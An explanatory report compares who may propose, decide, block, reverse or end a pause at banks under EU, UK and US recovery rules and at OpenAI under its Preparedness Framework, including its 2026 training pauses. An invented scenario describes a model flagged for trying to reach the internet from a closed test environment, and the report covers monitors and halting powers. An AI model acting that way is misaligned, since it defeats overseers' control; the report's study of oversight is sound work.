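# Who may invoke a pause or wind-down inside a bank or an AI developer

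## What does it mean to invoke a pause or a wind-down?

Large banks and the companies that build the most capable AI models both keep written plans for stopping. A bank's recovery plan lists what the bank would sell, cut or close if losses or withdrawals threatened its survival. An AI developer's safety framework lists the model abilities that would lead the company to add safeguards, halt training or hold back a release. Both are meant for situations in which a warning arrives, acting on it will cost a great deal, and someone in the firm must have the power to act.

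The drawbacks of stopping appear quickly and are easy to see. A bank may have to sell a profitable business at a poor price, or suspend its dividend when investors are already nervous. An AI developer pays for chips that sit idle while its rivals keep working. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stopped part of its work in the summer of 2026 while it tightened security, and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The benefit is harder to see, because if stopping prevents a disaster, nobody can prove afterwards that the disaster would have happened.

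Invoking a plan or a pause means formally deciding that it now applies and that the firm will carry out its measures. A trader who quietly trims a position or a researcher who lets a training job lapse hasn't invoked anything, because nobody has to answer for the choice or get permission to undo it. A pause temporarily stops the training, internal use or release of a model. A wind-down closes a business or activity in an orderly way, usually for good.

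### Three stages of a bank in trouble

In recovery, the bank keeps control of its own affairs. *Recovery Planning* (2018) is a former handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. It defined recovery as timely action by a bank to remain a going concern under considerable stress, when liquidation or takeover by the authorities is not yet imminent. The bank might issue new shares, stop paying dividends, sell a subsidiary, drop a product or limit its own growth. But the handbook warned that selling a business line that brings in much of the revenue could threaten the bank's survival.

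In a solvent wind-down, the firm also stays in charge, but it aims to leave the business rather than survive. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects smaller banks and building societies to prepare for this. Under the PRA's *Solvent exit planning for non-systemic banks and building societies* (2024), the firm repays or transfers every deposit while it can still meet its debts as they fall due, and then gives up its licence to take deposits. The firm decides whether, how and when to begin, and tells the PRA. It may first need consent from others, such as its parent company or, if it is a building society, its members. A firm need not be in distress to do this. For example, a bank that earns too little from deposits may choose another line of business.

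The largest banks fall outside that policy, but a narrower one applies to some of them. In *Trading activity wind-down* (2022), the PRA expects firms whose trading could affect UK financial stability to be able to close all or part of that trading in an orderly way.

In resolution, a public authority takes the decisions out of the bank's hands. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 countries and a few other financial centres, sets the international standard. FSB's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024) describes regimes in which authorities deal with a failing firm in an orderly manner, keep its vital services running and spare taxpayers the losses. In Britain the authority is the central bank. According to the Bank of England's *Operational guide to transfer resolution*, it may use its powers once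 a firm is failing or likely to fail and the other legal criteria are met. It also writes the resolution plan for each British bank, as the Bank of England's *Who we are and what we do* explains, whereas the recovery plan belongs to the bank. (American banks draft resolution plans of their own, which federal regulators review.)

These stages do not always happen in sequence. A bank that fails fast may go straight to resolution because it no longer has the time and money for a solvent wind-down. The PRA's policy statement on *Trading activity wind-down* also allows for winding down a trading business after resolution, as part of the restructuring.

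### What an AI developer can stop

At an AI company, "pause" can mean several measures that differ considerably in cost and in how easily the company can undo them.

| Measure | What stops | How easily the developer can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping one workload | A single job, such as a test in which a model runs code | Very easily: staff restart the job |
| Stopping a training run | The computation that is changing the model | Easily, from a saved copy, though lost time stays lost |
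| Restricting internal use | Access by some or all employees and internal systems | Easily: someone changes the permissions |
| Delaying a release | Nothing that customers already have | Easily: the company releases the model |
| Withdrawing a model in use | A service on which customers have come to rely | Simple technically, but some customers will have gone elsewhere |
| Ending a line of development | All further work on a type of model | With difficulty, once the staff have dispersed and the chips have other uses |

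OpenAI took the first four of these measures within a few weeks in 2026, so saying that it "paused" doesn't specify which measure is meant. By its own account, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind when the two weeks ended. Fortune's headline, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), suggests a general halt to training. OpenAI had already halted some individual workloads. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it also stopped internal work with an unreleased model, Astra, wherever that work fell short of new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) covers a separate measure, the delay of Astra's release.

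Delay and withdrawal both keep a model away from the public, but withdrawal may come too late. A company that delays a release can go ahead the next week if the worry turns out to be groundless. After a release, outsiders may have downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the company cannot get those copies back.

A measure that is easy to undo is also easier to authorise, because a false alarm does little harm. That's a good reason to let fairly junior staff stop a workload. But it is also easy to undo too early. Once a bank sells a subsidiary, the buyer owns it and the matter is settled, whereas people who opposed stopping a training run can press the developer to restart it a fortnight later.

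### Who is in the room

The board of directors oversees the company and can usually dismiss its chief executive. European law calls a bank's board the management body, a term that includes the executives who sit on it.

The chief executive runs the firm day to day and answers to the board. The directors learn much of what they know about a developing crisis through the chief executive's staff.

A bank's risk function assesses the risks of what the revenue-earning business units want to do, and it is separate from those units. The chief risk officer (CRO) leads it. AI developers have safety teams that do a comparable job for models, but practice is far less settled on whom those teams report to and what they may stop.

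Internal audit checks whether everyone else, including the risk function, followed the rules. It reports problems but does not run or halt the business. Bankers call the business units the first line of defence, the risk function the second and internal audit the third. The OCC handbook called for the second and third lines to be involved in both writing and carrying out the recovery plan.

### Five decision rights

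"Who can stop this?" sounds like one question. It is easier to answer as five, each about a separate decision right, meaning a defined power over a measure:

- To propose a measure is to put it formally before the person or body that decides, so that they have to answer.
- To decide is to invoke the measure or refuse to.
- To block is to prevent a measure from taking effect after someone has proposed it or decided on it. Withholding a necessary consent will do.
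- To reverse is to cancel a measure already in force, on the ground that it was a mistake.
- To end a measure is to find that it has done its work, and to let normal activity resume.

Someone who reverses a pause has concluded that the warning did not justify it, whereas someone who ends a pause has to judge whether the danger has since gone, and may still think the warning was entirely right. The two decisions look the same from outside, because the machines start up again either way.

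Companies can easily forget the last right. For example, an invented AI developer might have a short, clear policy under which any employee may propose halting a training run and the head of safety decides. The chief executive may block the halt within twelve hours, in writing, and the board may reverse it later. A halted run stays halted "until safeguards are adequate", but the policy doesn't say who decides whether they are.

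Suppose a monitoring system flags a model on Monday for trying to reach the internet from a closed test environment. An engineer proposes a halt, and the head of safety orders it that evening. The chief executive is unhappy with the order but doesn't block it. The board learns of the halt on Thursday and leaves the order in place.

Three weeks later, the security team has closed four of the six gaps it found. The head of training, who has missed one deadline and is about to miss another, decides that four is "adequate" and restarts the run. This neither overrules the head of safety nor breaks the policy, which never named who judges adequacy and so left the decision to the person who most wanted the run restarted. The head of safety can propose a second halt, but will now have to explain what has changed since the restart.

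Bank supervisors have considered who decides that a recovery or wind-down should end. The OCC handbook left it to the board and management together to determine that a bank was no longer in recovery, based on its current condition or projected figures. The PRA expects a named executive to be accountable for the arrangements throughout a solvent wind-down, including the judgement that it no longer makes sense. That could be because a new investor has appeared and the firm can restructure instead, or because the assets are worth less than expected, in which case the directors may have to turn to insolvency proceedings.

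OpenAI wrote that when work resumed in 2026, it reviewed each workload individually to determine whether it could safely restart. It did not say which person or committee, if any, had final authority. The company may well have an internal rule about this, but outsiders cannot tell whether the people who cleared each workload were also the people waiting for it.

### Approving a plan and activating it

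A board gives up nothing when it approves a recovery plan for a stress that hasn't happened. Activating the plan means deciding while the facts are in dispute and time is short, and some of the people deciding will lose by it. Activation can also make matters worse. The PRA tells firms to prepare for depositors rushing to withdraw, key staff resigning and creditors demanding full payment once news of a solvent wind-down gets out.

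British rules on recovery plans separate the board's approval of a plan from the process for choosing a recovery option, putting them under different headings of *Common provisions and recovery plans*. For solvent wind-downs, the PRA asks for two documents. A firm writes a "solvent exit analysis" in normal times, however unlikely a wind-down seems, and reviews it at least every three years. It writes an "execution plan" only when a wind-down becomes a reasonable prospect or the PRA asks for one, and the board or another senior body must challenge and approve that plan. Starting the wind-down takes a further decision. The firm's warning indicators therefore have to trigger early enough for it to complete these steps while it still has the money and staff it needs.

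A warning level does not activate anything by itself. Under the OCC handbook, a bank always had to report the breach of a trigger (capital falling below 6%, for example) to senior management or the board, but the breach did not mean that the bank was in recovery or that anyone had to act. Closer monitoring could be a sufficient response, and the bank could also act without a breach. Banks need some of that freedom because a crisis seldom matches the one in the plan. But it also means that a firm can follow its escalation procedure perfectly and still take no action.

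According to the handbook, a bank's usual committees and delegations might also no longer be suitable once it invoked its plan. For example, a bank may routinely pass large decisions up to its parent holding company. In a crisis, the parent's interests can differ from the bank's, and the parent's managers may sit on the bank's board.

The OCC (2026) has since withdrawn the handbook, along with the guidelines behind it, in March 2026. In its final rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), the agency argued that recovery planning documents are largely conjectural and "likely to be irrelevant or of limited utility" under stress, and that managers should be free to respond to the facts at the time. One opponent answered that a bank without a plan may panic and destroy value rapidly. Another complained that the agency had produced no evidence for its view. The OCC replied that it relied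 on its supervisors' observations and expert judgement. It added that when it extended the guidelines to more banks after the failures of 2023, it had not relied on any observation of banks using their plans in that crisis.

The OCC makes a good case against elaborate scenarios, but its case is much weaker against the pages that specify who decides, because a bank needs someone to decide in every scenario, including the ones nobody imagined. Freeing "management" to respond does not settle which manager may sell a subsidiary when two managers disagree.

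AI developers have much less experience of invoking a pause or wind-down. OpenAI first published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. According to Fortune, the company first paused parts of its development over safety concerns in the summer of 2026. A developer can also take back a commitment before having to act on it. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but Axios reported that it rolled back that promise in February 2026.

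## Who approves, owns and activates a bank's recovery plan?

In most large European banks, specialists write the recovery plan, the board approves it, and the chief executive decides whether to use it. After approval, other people have to watch the warning indicators, pass warnings upwards, and tell the supervisor what the bank has decided. A plan can stall at any of these steps if it doesn't make clear who is responsible for it.

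The main EU law is the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive, formally the European Union's *Directive 2014/59/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). Under Article 5, a bank's recovery plan may not count on extraordinary public support, and the bank must update it at least once a year. (A bank inside a group normally relies on its parent's plan, unless supervisors ask it for one of its own.)

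The EU amended the directive in March 2026, mainly to change the rules on early intervention by supervisors and on resolution. It did not change Articles 5 to 9, which govern recovery plans and their indicators. Member states must write the core reforms into national law by 11 May 2028, according to the law firm De Brauw (2026).

### Writing the plan and checking it

A second EU law, Delegated Regulation 2016/1075, fills in the detail. Under its Article 5, the part of the plan on governance must describe at least:

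- who prepares, updates and would carry out each section, which individual has overall responsibility for keeping the plan up to date, and how the plan fits into the running of the bank or group;
- how the bank approves the plan, including whether internal audit, an external auditor or a risk committee has reviewed it, and confirmation that the management body has assessed and approved it;
- what happens once the bank hits an indicator: who takes part, what procedure they follow, how long they have to decide, and when and how they inform the authorities;
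- how the plan fits with ordinary risk management, including the early warning signals that come before the indicators;
- how the people deciding will get reliable figures quickly under stress.

The second item requires a plan only to state whether auditors or a risk committee reviewed it, so a bank whose auditors never saw the plan can comply by saying so. The management body's approval, by contrast, is compulsory. The list has no item on who may end the recovery phase, a decision that the OCC's old handbook gave to the board and management together.

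The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards for the EU's bank supervisors, has checked how banks fill in these sections. Its *Comparative Report on Governance Arrangements and Recovery Indicators* (2016) covers the plans of 26 cross-border banking groups with parents in 12 EU countries. The groups submitted these plans during 2015, and some had written theirs before the directive took effect in their own country, so the findings reflect an early stage of the practice. They also cover only what banks wrote in their plans, and a bank may act differently in a crisis.

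The groups differed in who led the drafting. Seven gave the job to existing committees, five to one or two senior executives such as the chief financial officer (CFO) or the CRO, four to a special team, and three to an executive and a committee together. The EBA couldn't tell who led it in the other seven. One plan didn't describe the process and referred the reader to the bank's intranet.

Most groups drew on many head-office departments, including risk, treasury, legal and communications, but consulted their subsidiaries much less. Only ten plans mentioned local managers helping to prepare the group plan, and most of those gave little detail. This is odd, because a group in trouble may well try to sell a subsidiary, and the people who run it know best how long a sale would take.

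Internal audit had reviewed the plan in half of the groups, while only a few sent it to their external auditors. Auditors can check whether the people listed in a plan still work at the bank and whether two committees both think they are in charge, a problem the EBA found often. However, they can't tell a bank whether its plan would work in a future crisis.

### What the board approves

Under Article 5(9) of the directive, the management body must assess and approve the plan before the bank submits it to the supervisor. Article 7(7) puts the same duty on the management body of the company that draws up a group plan. The supervisor then has six months to review the plan and may send it back for revision.

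Nearly all the groups in the EBA sample met this requirement. In countries where banks have two boards, one of executives who manage the bank and one of outsiders who supervise them, both boards usually approved the plan. A lower committee gave the final approval in only two groups, and in one of them the board had delegated the task.

Approval by subsidiary boards was much rarer, with only two plans requiring them to approve the parts about their own companies. When a group plan is activated, it may assume that a subsidiary will lend its spare cash to the parent. The subsidiary's directors may refuse, because they generally owe their duties to the subsidiary. They will find it easier to refuse if nobody asked them to agree beforehand.

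### From an indicator to a decision

Each plan contains indicators, such as a capital ratio or a measure of available cash, that mark the points at which the bank may use the plan. In most groups, a central risk or treasury unit monitored these indicators. In a very few, each indicator had an owner, who had to watch it and alert the CRO, the CFO or a crisis committee when it crossed its threshold. The EBA listed this among the best practices it saw. Assigning an owner takes little effort, and it prevents several people from seeing a bad number and each assuming that another has reported it.

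Most plans then divided escalation among three levels. Operational staff monitored the figures and later carried out the measures the bank chose. A coordinating group, which could be a crisis committee or a few top executives such as the CFO and CRO, managed the crisis and prepared the decision. The leadership level decided whether to begin recovery and which measures to take. According to the EBA, this level was usually the chief executive and less often the board.

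Roughly a third of the plans didn't identify the function or person involved in the decision. Some stated only that it was "highly probable" that the bank would set up a special committee. Others set one up but filled it with members of the ordinary risk committees, which made it hard to tell which committee was in charge at which stage. Joint leadership of these committees was fairly common, and the EBA noted that it could cause difficulty if the leaders disagreed. Boards had approved almost all of these plans.

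Under Article 9 of the directive, the management body may take measures from the plan before the bank has hit the relevant indicator, if it thinks this appropriate. It may also decline to act after the bank has hit an indicator. The bank must notify its supervisor of either decision "without delay".

The EBA's *Guidelines on recovery plan indicators under Article 9 of Directive 2014/59/EU* (2021) give a practical reason for this freedom. A bank sometimes breaches an indicator although its condition hasn't really worsened, so a breach should prompt the bank to examine its position. Some banks in the 2016 sample were so worried about false alarms that they wouldn't start recovery until two or more indicators had been breached together, in some cases for two or three months or quarters in a row. The EBA replied that the rules only required the right people to meet and decide what to do.

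This is a good answer to the banks, but a true alarm may also produce nothing more than a meeting, as it could under the OCC's old handbook. In some of the plans it would have produced less, since a breach led only to closer monitoring. Article 9 restrains the management body only by making it report its choice. The 2021 guidelines add that the bank owes the supervisor a clear and reasoned explanation whether it acts or not. (Supervisors can order some measures under separate powers.)

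The common practice of leaving activation to the chief executive only partly fits the wording of Article 9, because the chief executive is only one member of the management body. Read literally, the article reserves for that body the decisions to act before the bank hits an indicator and not to act afterwards. A plan that lets the chief executive activate measures alone once the bank has hit an indicator seems compatible with this, but it is harder to defend letting the chief executive decide alone to do nothing.

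If that reading is right, the law makes refusal the harder decision to take alone. That seems sensible, because a bank also fails to act when nobody makes a decision. The protection may be weaker in countries where banks have two boards. "Management body" covers both boards there, so a bank might leave the judgement to its executives, with no outside director taking part.

Banking groups also have to plan for trouble that starts in a subsidiary. About half of the plans didn't mention what the parent would do if a subsidiary entered recovery, or what would happen in the subsidiaries if the whole group did. A few had a useful safeguard. If a local indicator was breached and the local board chose not to act, the matter went up to the group.

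The last step is telling the supervisor. Nearly all the plans in 2016 mentioned this, but they often had the bank notify the supervisor only once it had begun recovery, rather than when it breached an indicator. The supervisor would then not have heard about a warning that the bank chose to ignore. The EBA tightened this in 2021, and banks should now complete the internal escalation within one business day of the breach and notify the supervisor within one further business day.

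### A liquidity warning on a Friday

In an invented example, a medium-sized euro-area bank has a single board of eleven directors. Its plan lets the chief executive activate recovery measures alone, except for selling a subsidiary or issuing shares, which the board has kept for itself. The plan also requires the chief executive to refer any refusal to the board.

| Time | What happens | Who may decide |
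|---|---|---|
| Friday, 14:00 | Available cash falls below a recovery indicator after two large companies withdraw deposits. The indicator's owner, the head of liquidity risk, checks that the figure is right. | Nobody has a choice yet: the owner must report the breach. |
| 14:45 | The head of liquidity risk tells the CRO and the CFO. | Either of them may call the crisis committee. |
| 16:00 | The committee meets: CFO, CRO, treasurer, chief operating officer, and the heads of legal and regulatory affairs. | The committee may take steps within its ordinary limits, such as slowing new lending. It may propose activation but may not order it. |
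| 17:30 | The committee splits. The CRO wants to activate the plan. The CFO expects one of the companies to bring its money back on Monday. | The chief executive may activate the plan without the board. |
| 18:15 | The chief executive sides with the CFO and declines. | The refusal goes to the board, and the chair calls a meeting. |
| Saturday, 10:00 | Eight of the eleven directors join by video, enough for a valid meeting. The CRO and the CFO each put their case. | The board may activate the plan or confirm the refusal. |
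| 12:30 | The board activates the plan. It approves borrowing against the bank's securities and asks for a proposal on selling a subsidiary. | The board has decided, and the bank must now tell the supervisor. |
| 12:45 | The head of regulatory affairs telephones the supervisor. | The bank keeps the decision, though the supervisor may press it to do more. |

Without the full board, the committee could have taken small steps on Friday evening, the chief executive could have activated most of the plan, and the chair could have called a meeting. The CRO, who was right about the danger in this example, could only propose action. If the plan hadn't required the refusal to go to the board, the matter would probably have waited until Monday, and the CRO would have had to bypass the chief executive to reopen it.

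The official timetable would have allowed that delay. The directive doesn't count weekends or public holidays as business days, so after a breach on Friday afternoon, the bank has until Monday to complete the escalation and until Tuesday to notify the supervisor. Customers with instant payments can move their money all weekend, but the bank can't sell securities because the markets are closed. A bank could meet both deadlines and still have lost much of its deposits by Monday morning.

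Once the board has decided to act or not to act, Article 9 requires the bank to report that decision without delay, so the call on Saturday was due even though the bank had three more days to report the breach. This gives a nervous management a slightly perverse reason to put off deciding, because a bank that is still "assessing the situation" has no decision to report yet.

Activating the plan also doesn't let the board complete every recovery option immediately. The bank can usually borrow against securities it has already prepared as soon as the central bank or the markets open. But selling a subsidiary requires a buyer, and issuing shares may require a shareholder vote, so on Saturday the board can only start those processes.

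### The British manager who owns the plan

British banks must describe much the same things in their plans, because the UK kept the text of Article 5 of the EU regulation after leaving the EU. The board's role is older than that regulation. Under PRA rules that applied from 2014, the governing body had to oversee and approve the plan, the audit committee had to review it, and the firm had to nominate an executive director to take charge of it.

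The Senior Managers Regime then made that last duty more personal by making individual executives answer to the regulators for defined areas of a firm's business. The PRA's *Allocation of Responsibilities and Notifications Instrument 2019* (2019) includes "responsibility for developing and maintaining the firm's recovery plan" among the duties that a firm must assign to a senior manager. The same person oversees the internal processes around the plan. If the plan is out of date or its contact list is wrong, the regulators know who is responsible and can penalise that person in some circumstances.

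But owning the plan doesn't include the power to activate it. The manager has to produce a usable document and keep it current, but that duty doesn't allow them to overrule a chief executive who would rather wait. Ownership probably helps indirectly, because someone who will have to explain the plan afterwards has a strong reason to get awkward questions settled beforehand, including who decides when the chief executive and the CRO disagree.

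Responsibility for a liquidity crisis may also be divided. The PRA's *Prescribed Responsibilities* lists three separate duties: managing the firm's capital, funding and liquidity; running its treasury; and maintaining its recovery plan. One executive may hold more than one of these. If three people hold them, one knows how much cash is left, another knows how to raise more and the third knows the plan, and the bank still needs a rule about which of them can call an urgent board meeting.

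The PRA has tried to stop firms from treating recovery planning as paperwork. When it assesses a plan, it looks for evidence that the firm could use it and considers whether the board and senior management can show how they would carry it out. This is a better test than whether the board signed the plan, because some boards in the EBA's sample signed plans that gave nobody the final say.

From 1 April 2026, the PRA also allows small domestic deposit takers to review their recovery plans every two years instead of annually, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA policy statement on amendments to resolution assessment threshold*. The PRA still expects new and growing banks to review theirs more often, and advises any small firm to update its plan early if a change could materially affect it.

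The PRA also expects banks with large trading businesses to plan for winding down that trading. In recovery, the bank's own leaders decide whether to do this, but they can't carry it out alone. To exit a long-dated derivative early, a bank generally needs the other side to agree to end the contract or let another firm take it over. These negotiations can take months after the board orders the wind-down. This measure, more than most, may be of little use if the board decides late, because the other side can ask a higher price from a bank it knows is in a hurry.

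### American banks without the OCC's guidelines

In the United States, the OCC's guidelines (12 CFR Part 30, Appendix E) used to divide the work between managers and directors. Management drew up the plan, reviewed it at least once a year and revised it when the bank changed. The board, or one of its committees, oversaw the process and approved the plan, also at least once a year.

The guidelines were looser about activation. A plan had to contain procedures for escalating decisions to senior management, the board or a suitable board committee, whichever the bank chose. So an American bank, like a European one, could have a board-approved plan that the chief executive alone would activate.

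The OCC's withdrawal of the guidelines, set out in the Federal Register, took effect on 1 May 2026. In 2016, the guidelines applied to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The OCC raised that threshold to $250 billion in 2018. A revision in October 2024 lowered it to $100 billion and added a standard for testing the plans. Thirteen months later, the OCC proposed to withdraw the guidelines.

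Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC as Comptroller of the Currency, argued in an OCC statement (2026) that such guidelines "distract from the real work of running a safe and sound institution". A bank may still keep a recovery plan if it finds one useful, but OCC examiners will no longer ask to see it. As far as the OCC is concerned, the bank can now set its own internal rules on whether the board must approve the plan and who may activate it.

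The OCC still expects every bank to have one related document, a formal contingency funding plan, which sets out where the bank would find cash under stress. The agency asked for comments on making this expectation a binding regulation, then decided against it for now. Guidance that American regulators issued jointly in 2010 calls for these plans to include clear lines of responsibility and escalation procedures.

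In the Friday example, an American bank could still use its contingency funding plan, which would quite possibly be more useful than a recovery plan for the first few hours. But a contingency funding plan deals with cash. If the bank had also lost so much money that it needed to sell a business or raise capital, its leaders would have to find a procedure elsewhere or make one up.

### Practice runs and real activations

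Outsiders can rarely tell whether a bank has formally activated its recovery plan. The bank notifies its supervisor under Article 9, but the supervisor doesn't publish the notice, and the bank has good reason to keep quiet because the news could alarm depositors. The lack of well-known cases is therefore weak evidence that activation never happens.

Regulators have seen more, but they have published little about it. In 2020 the EBA surveyed supervisors on how recovery indicators had performed in the Covid-19 pandemic and in earlier crises at individual banks. Its guidelines of the following year report that indicators had often triggered too late. That finding doesn't show how many boards met or what they decided. The OCC criticized the plans, but it didn't describe in the Federal Register any bank that had tried to use one.

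The next best evidence comes from dry runs, in which managers act out a crisis using the real plan, usually to test escalation. Only two of the 26 groups in the EBA's 2016 sample had held one. They repeated it every one or two years and corrected the weaknesses they found, especially in escalation, in the next version of the plan.

Ten years later, in April 2026, the EBA returned to the subject with its *Report on Recovery Plans Dry Runs* (2026), the month after the OCC announced that it was giving up its own testing standard. According to A&O Shearman's *EBA report on recovery plans dry runs* (2026), the agency looked at plans from 16 cross-border groups with parent companies in ten EU countries. Cyprus Mail's *Banks urged to embed dry runs within broader risk management* (2026) reports that most of the banks found the exercises valuable but ran them in very different ways. The EBA offered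 its findings as benchmarks and did not impose a single method.

The two agencies may disagree less than they appear to. A dry run depends on an imagined scenario, as do the written plans that the OCC criticised, but much of what it tests would be the same in any crisis, such as whether the CRO can reach the chair on a Saturday and whether eight directors can join a call at short notice. Discovering such faults in an exercise is far less damaging than discovering them in a bank run.

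Dry runs are much less informative about whether a board would carry out the plan in a real crisis. The directors know that they won't actually have to sell anything, and a chief executive who activates the plan in a rehearsal risks nothing. Future exercises may at least include more of the authorities involved, since the EBA is preparing for a new mandate to coordinate simulations across the EU in which bank supervisors and resolution authorities would practise together.

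## Who may halt a model at OpenAI?

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, decides whether to hold back a model or stop its training. A group of senior staff advises on the decision, and the board can overturn it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety framework, sets out these rules, mainly in Appendix B.

OpenAI's board doesn't have to approve the Preparedness Framework, whereas a European bank's board has to approve the bank's recovery plan. When someone proposes a change to the framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides, which is also the process for decisions about a model. Unless the board steps in, the chief executive therefore makes the final decision both on halting a model and on the rules for halting one.

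The framework covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI has committed to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

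### From a test result to a decision

A model normally goes through these steps before release:

1. Staff run automated tests and send the results to SAG in a Capabilities Report.
2. SAG, a group of OpenAI leaders from different departments, judges whether the model has reached High or Critical. It can ask for deeper tests first.
3. If the model has reached either level, staff set out the planned safeguards, and the evidence that they work, in a Safeguards Report.
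4. SAG judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or recommend stronger safeguards or a narrower release.
5. The chief executive or a delegate accepts or rejects the recommendation, and accepts whatever risk remains.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand reports. The full board can reverse it or order a different course.

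SAG has the final say on a few technical matters, such as whether the framework covers a doubtful case, but it only advises on whether to release a model. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms, as well as its chair, who decides the group's position. SAG must "strive" to recommend steps that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

OpenAI specified that its leadership can decide without SAG, which has no power to "filibuster". A slow or divided SAG therefore can't hold up a release or a halt. This is useful in an emergency, because the chief executive can stop a model without convening anyone.

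SAG is in much the same position as the chief risk officer in the earlier example of a bank losing deposits on a Friday, who could propose activating the plan but could not order it. Under that bank's plan, the chief executive's refusal went to the board. Appendix B does not require anyone to tell the directors if the chief executive rejects SAG's advice to delay a model, although the SSC can ask.

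OpenAI promises to document SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary of the test results and recommendations, subject to limits on sensitive information. If a chief executive overruled SAG, much of the staff would probably find out. That may be a significant deterrent, since OpenAI depends on researchers whom its rivals would gladly hire.

SAG also depends on the people who run the tests. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness who would set risk thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards or a restricted release. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026).

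### The board's power to reverse

OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023, a month after its board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The company announced that its leadership would make the decisions and that the board could reverse them. SAG was to send its reports to both at the same time.

The 2025 version keeps the board's power to reverse decisions "where necessary" and adds a power to "mandate a revised course of action", so the board's formal powers are slightly broader than before. But Appendix B, which gives the SSC "visibility into processes" and lets it request reports, doesn't repeat the promise that SAG's reports would go to the directors automatically. The board may therefore hear about fewer of the decisions it could reverse.

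Appendix B also lets the full board reverse decisions, while the committee only reviews them. OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware made a similar power a condition of its 2025 restructuring. Appendix B doesn't mention this power, so someone reading just the framework would think the committee could only review decisions. The power applies to releases, so stopping a training run against the chief executive's wishes would apparently require the full board.

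OpenAI also changed when it tests for dangerous abilities, which affects how early a warning would arrive. The 2023 version called for tests at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled, according to a summary posted at the time, *OpenAI preparedness framework*. The 2025 version requires tests before deployment, and during development only if forecasts suggest that the model could be dangerous by then. OpenAI also gave safety drills a lower priority, preferring to attack and assess its safeguards continuously. That may well test the safeguards better, but it gives managers no practice in deciding to stop, which is the main purpose of a bank's dry runs.

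### What the Irish subsidiary's board oversees

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) wrote when publishing it that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document refers back to Appendix B for details of who decides on a deployment.

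The new document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, which counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The new document starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks under the new document, staff must also record the foreseeable conditions in which their reasons would no longer hold. This record could help someone who later wants to withdraw the model by letting them point to a condition the company itself wrote down.

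The main addition to the chain of command is the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of OpenAI's most powerful models in the EU. The board oversees the models' systemic risks "for EU purposes". The document doesn't specify what the board may do if it disagrees with headquarters. Its directors could presumably refuse to offer a model in the EU, since their company answers for it there, but they have no evident way to stop a training run in the United States.

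SAG, executive leaders and several named officers, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel, may propose changes to the new framework. Material changes go "for oversight" to the Irish board and to the SSC, which sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, but don't need their approval. OpenAI must publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days, so it can't weaken the new framework quietly. The Preparedness Framework has no such deadline.

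### If a rival releases a dangerous model first

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protections. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

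One reasonable argument for this clause is that OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to help make a biological weapon if anyone can already download a model that will help. If OpenAI trained its model to refuse such requests, monitored its users and checked their identities, while a rival did none of this, OpenAI might then drop the identity checks, but it could not drop all its safeguards.

OpenAI itself judges the overall risk, and would do so while losing customers to the rival. The minimum also depends on the least careful company, so if a second rival is more reckless than the first, OpenAI may relax its safeguards again. OpenAI included the comparison with the rival to avoid "a race to the bottom", and it would probably slow such a race. The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition because outsiders can check whether OpenAI has made one.

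The clause could also shorten a halt at Critical, which lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. Lowering that standard would make it easier to meet. Appendix B doesn't assign this decision to anyone in particular, so it falls to the chief executive. Even without the clause, SAG considers other companies' releases when it judges whether a model is safe enough. OpenAI did not cite the clause in its August and September statements on Astra, the model at the centre of the 2026 pauses.

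### The pauses of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI stopped or withheld the following:

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or withheld | Who or what raised the concern | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Internal access to a model trained for long tasks | Failures seen during internal use | Access resumed with new safeguards |
| July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | A security incident, noticed by OpenAI's security team and by the company affected | OpenAI cleared the workloads one by one |
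| July–August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The same incident | Training resumed after two weeks |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The incident and early test results for Astra | OpenAI restarted the run under new requirements |
| 7 August | Astra work below a new security standard, and Astra's release | Internal tests and expert assessments | OpenAI moved work to secure systems and released the model on 3 September |
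| Late September | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | An automated monitor | OpenAI described the resumption of training on 23 October |
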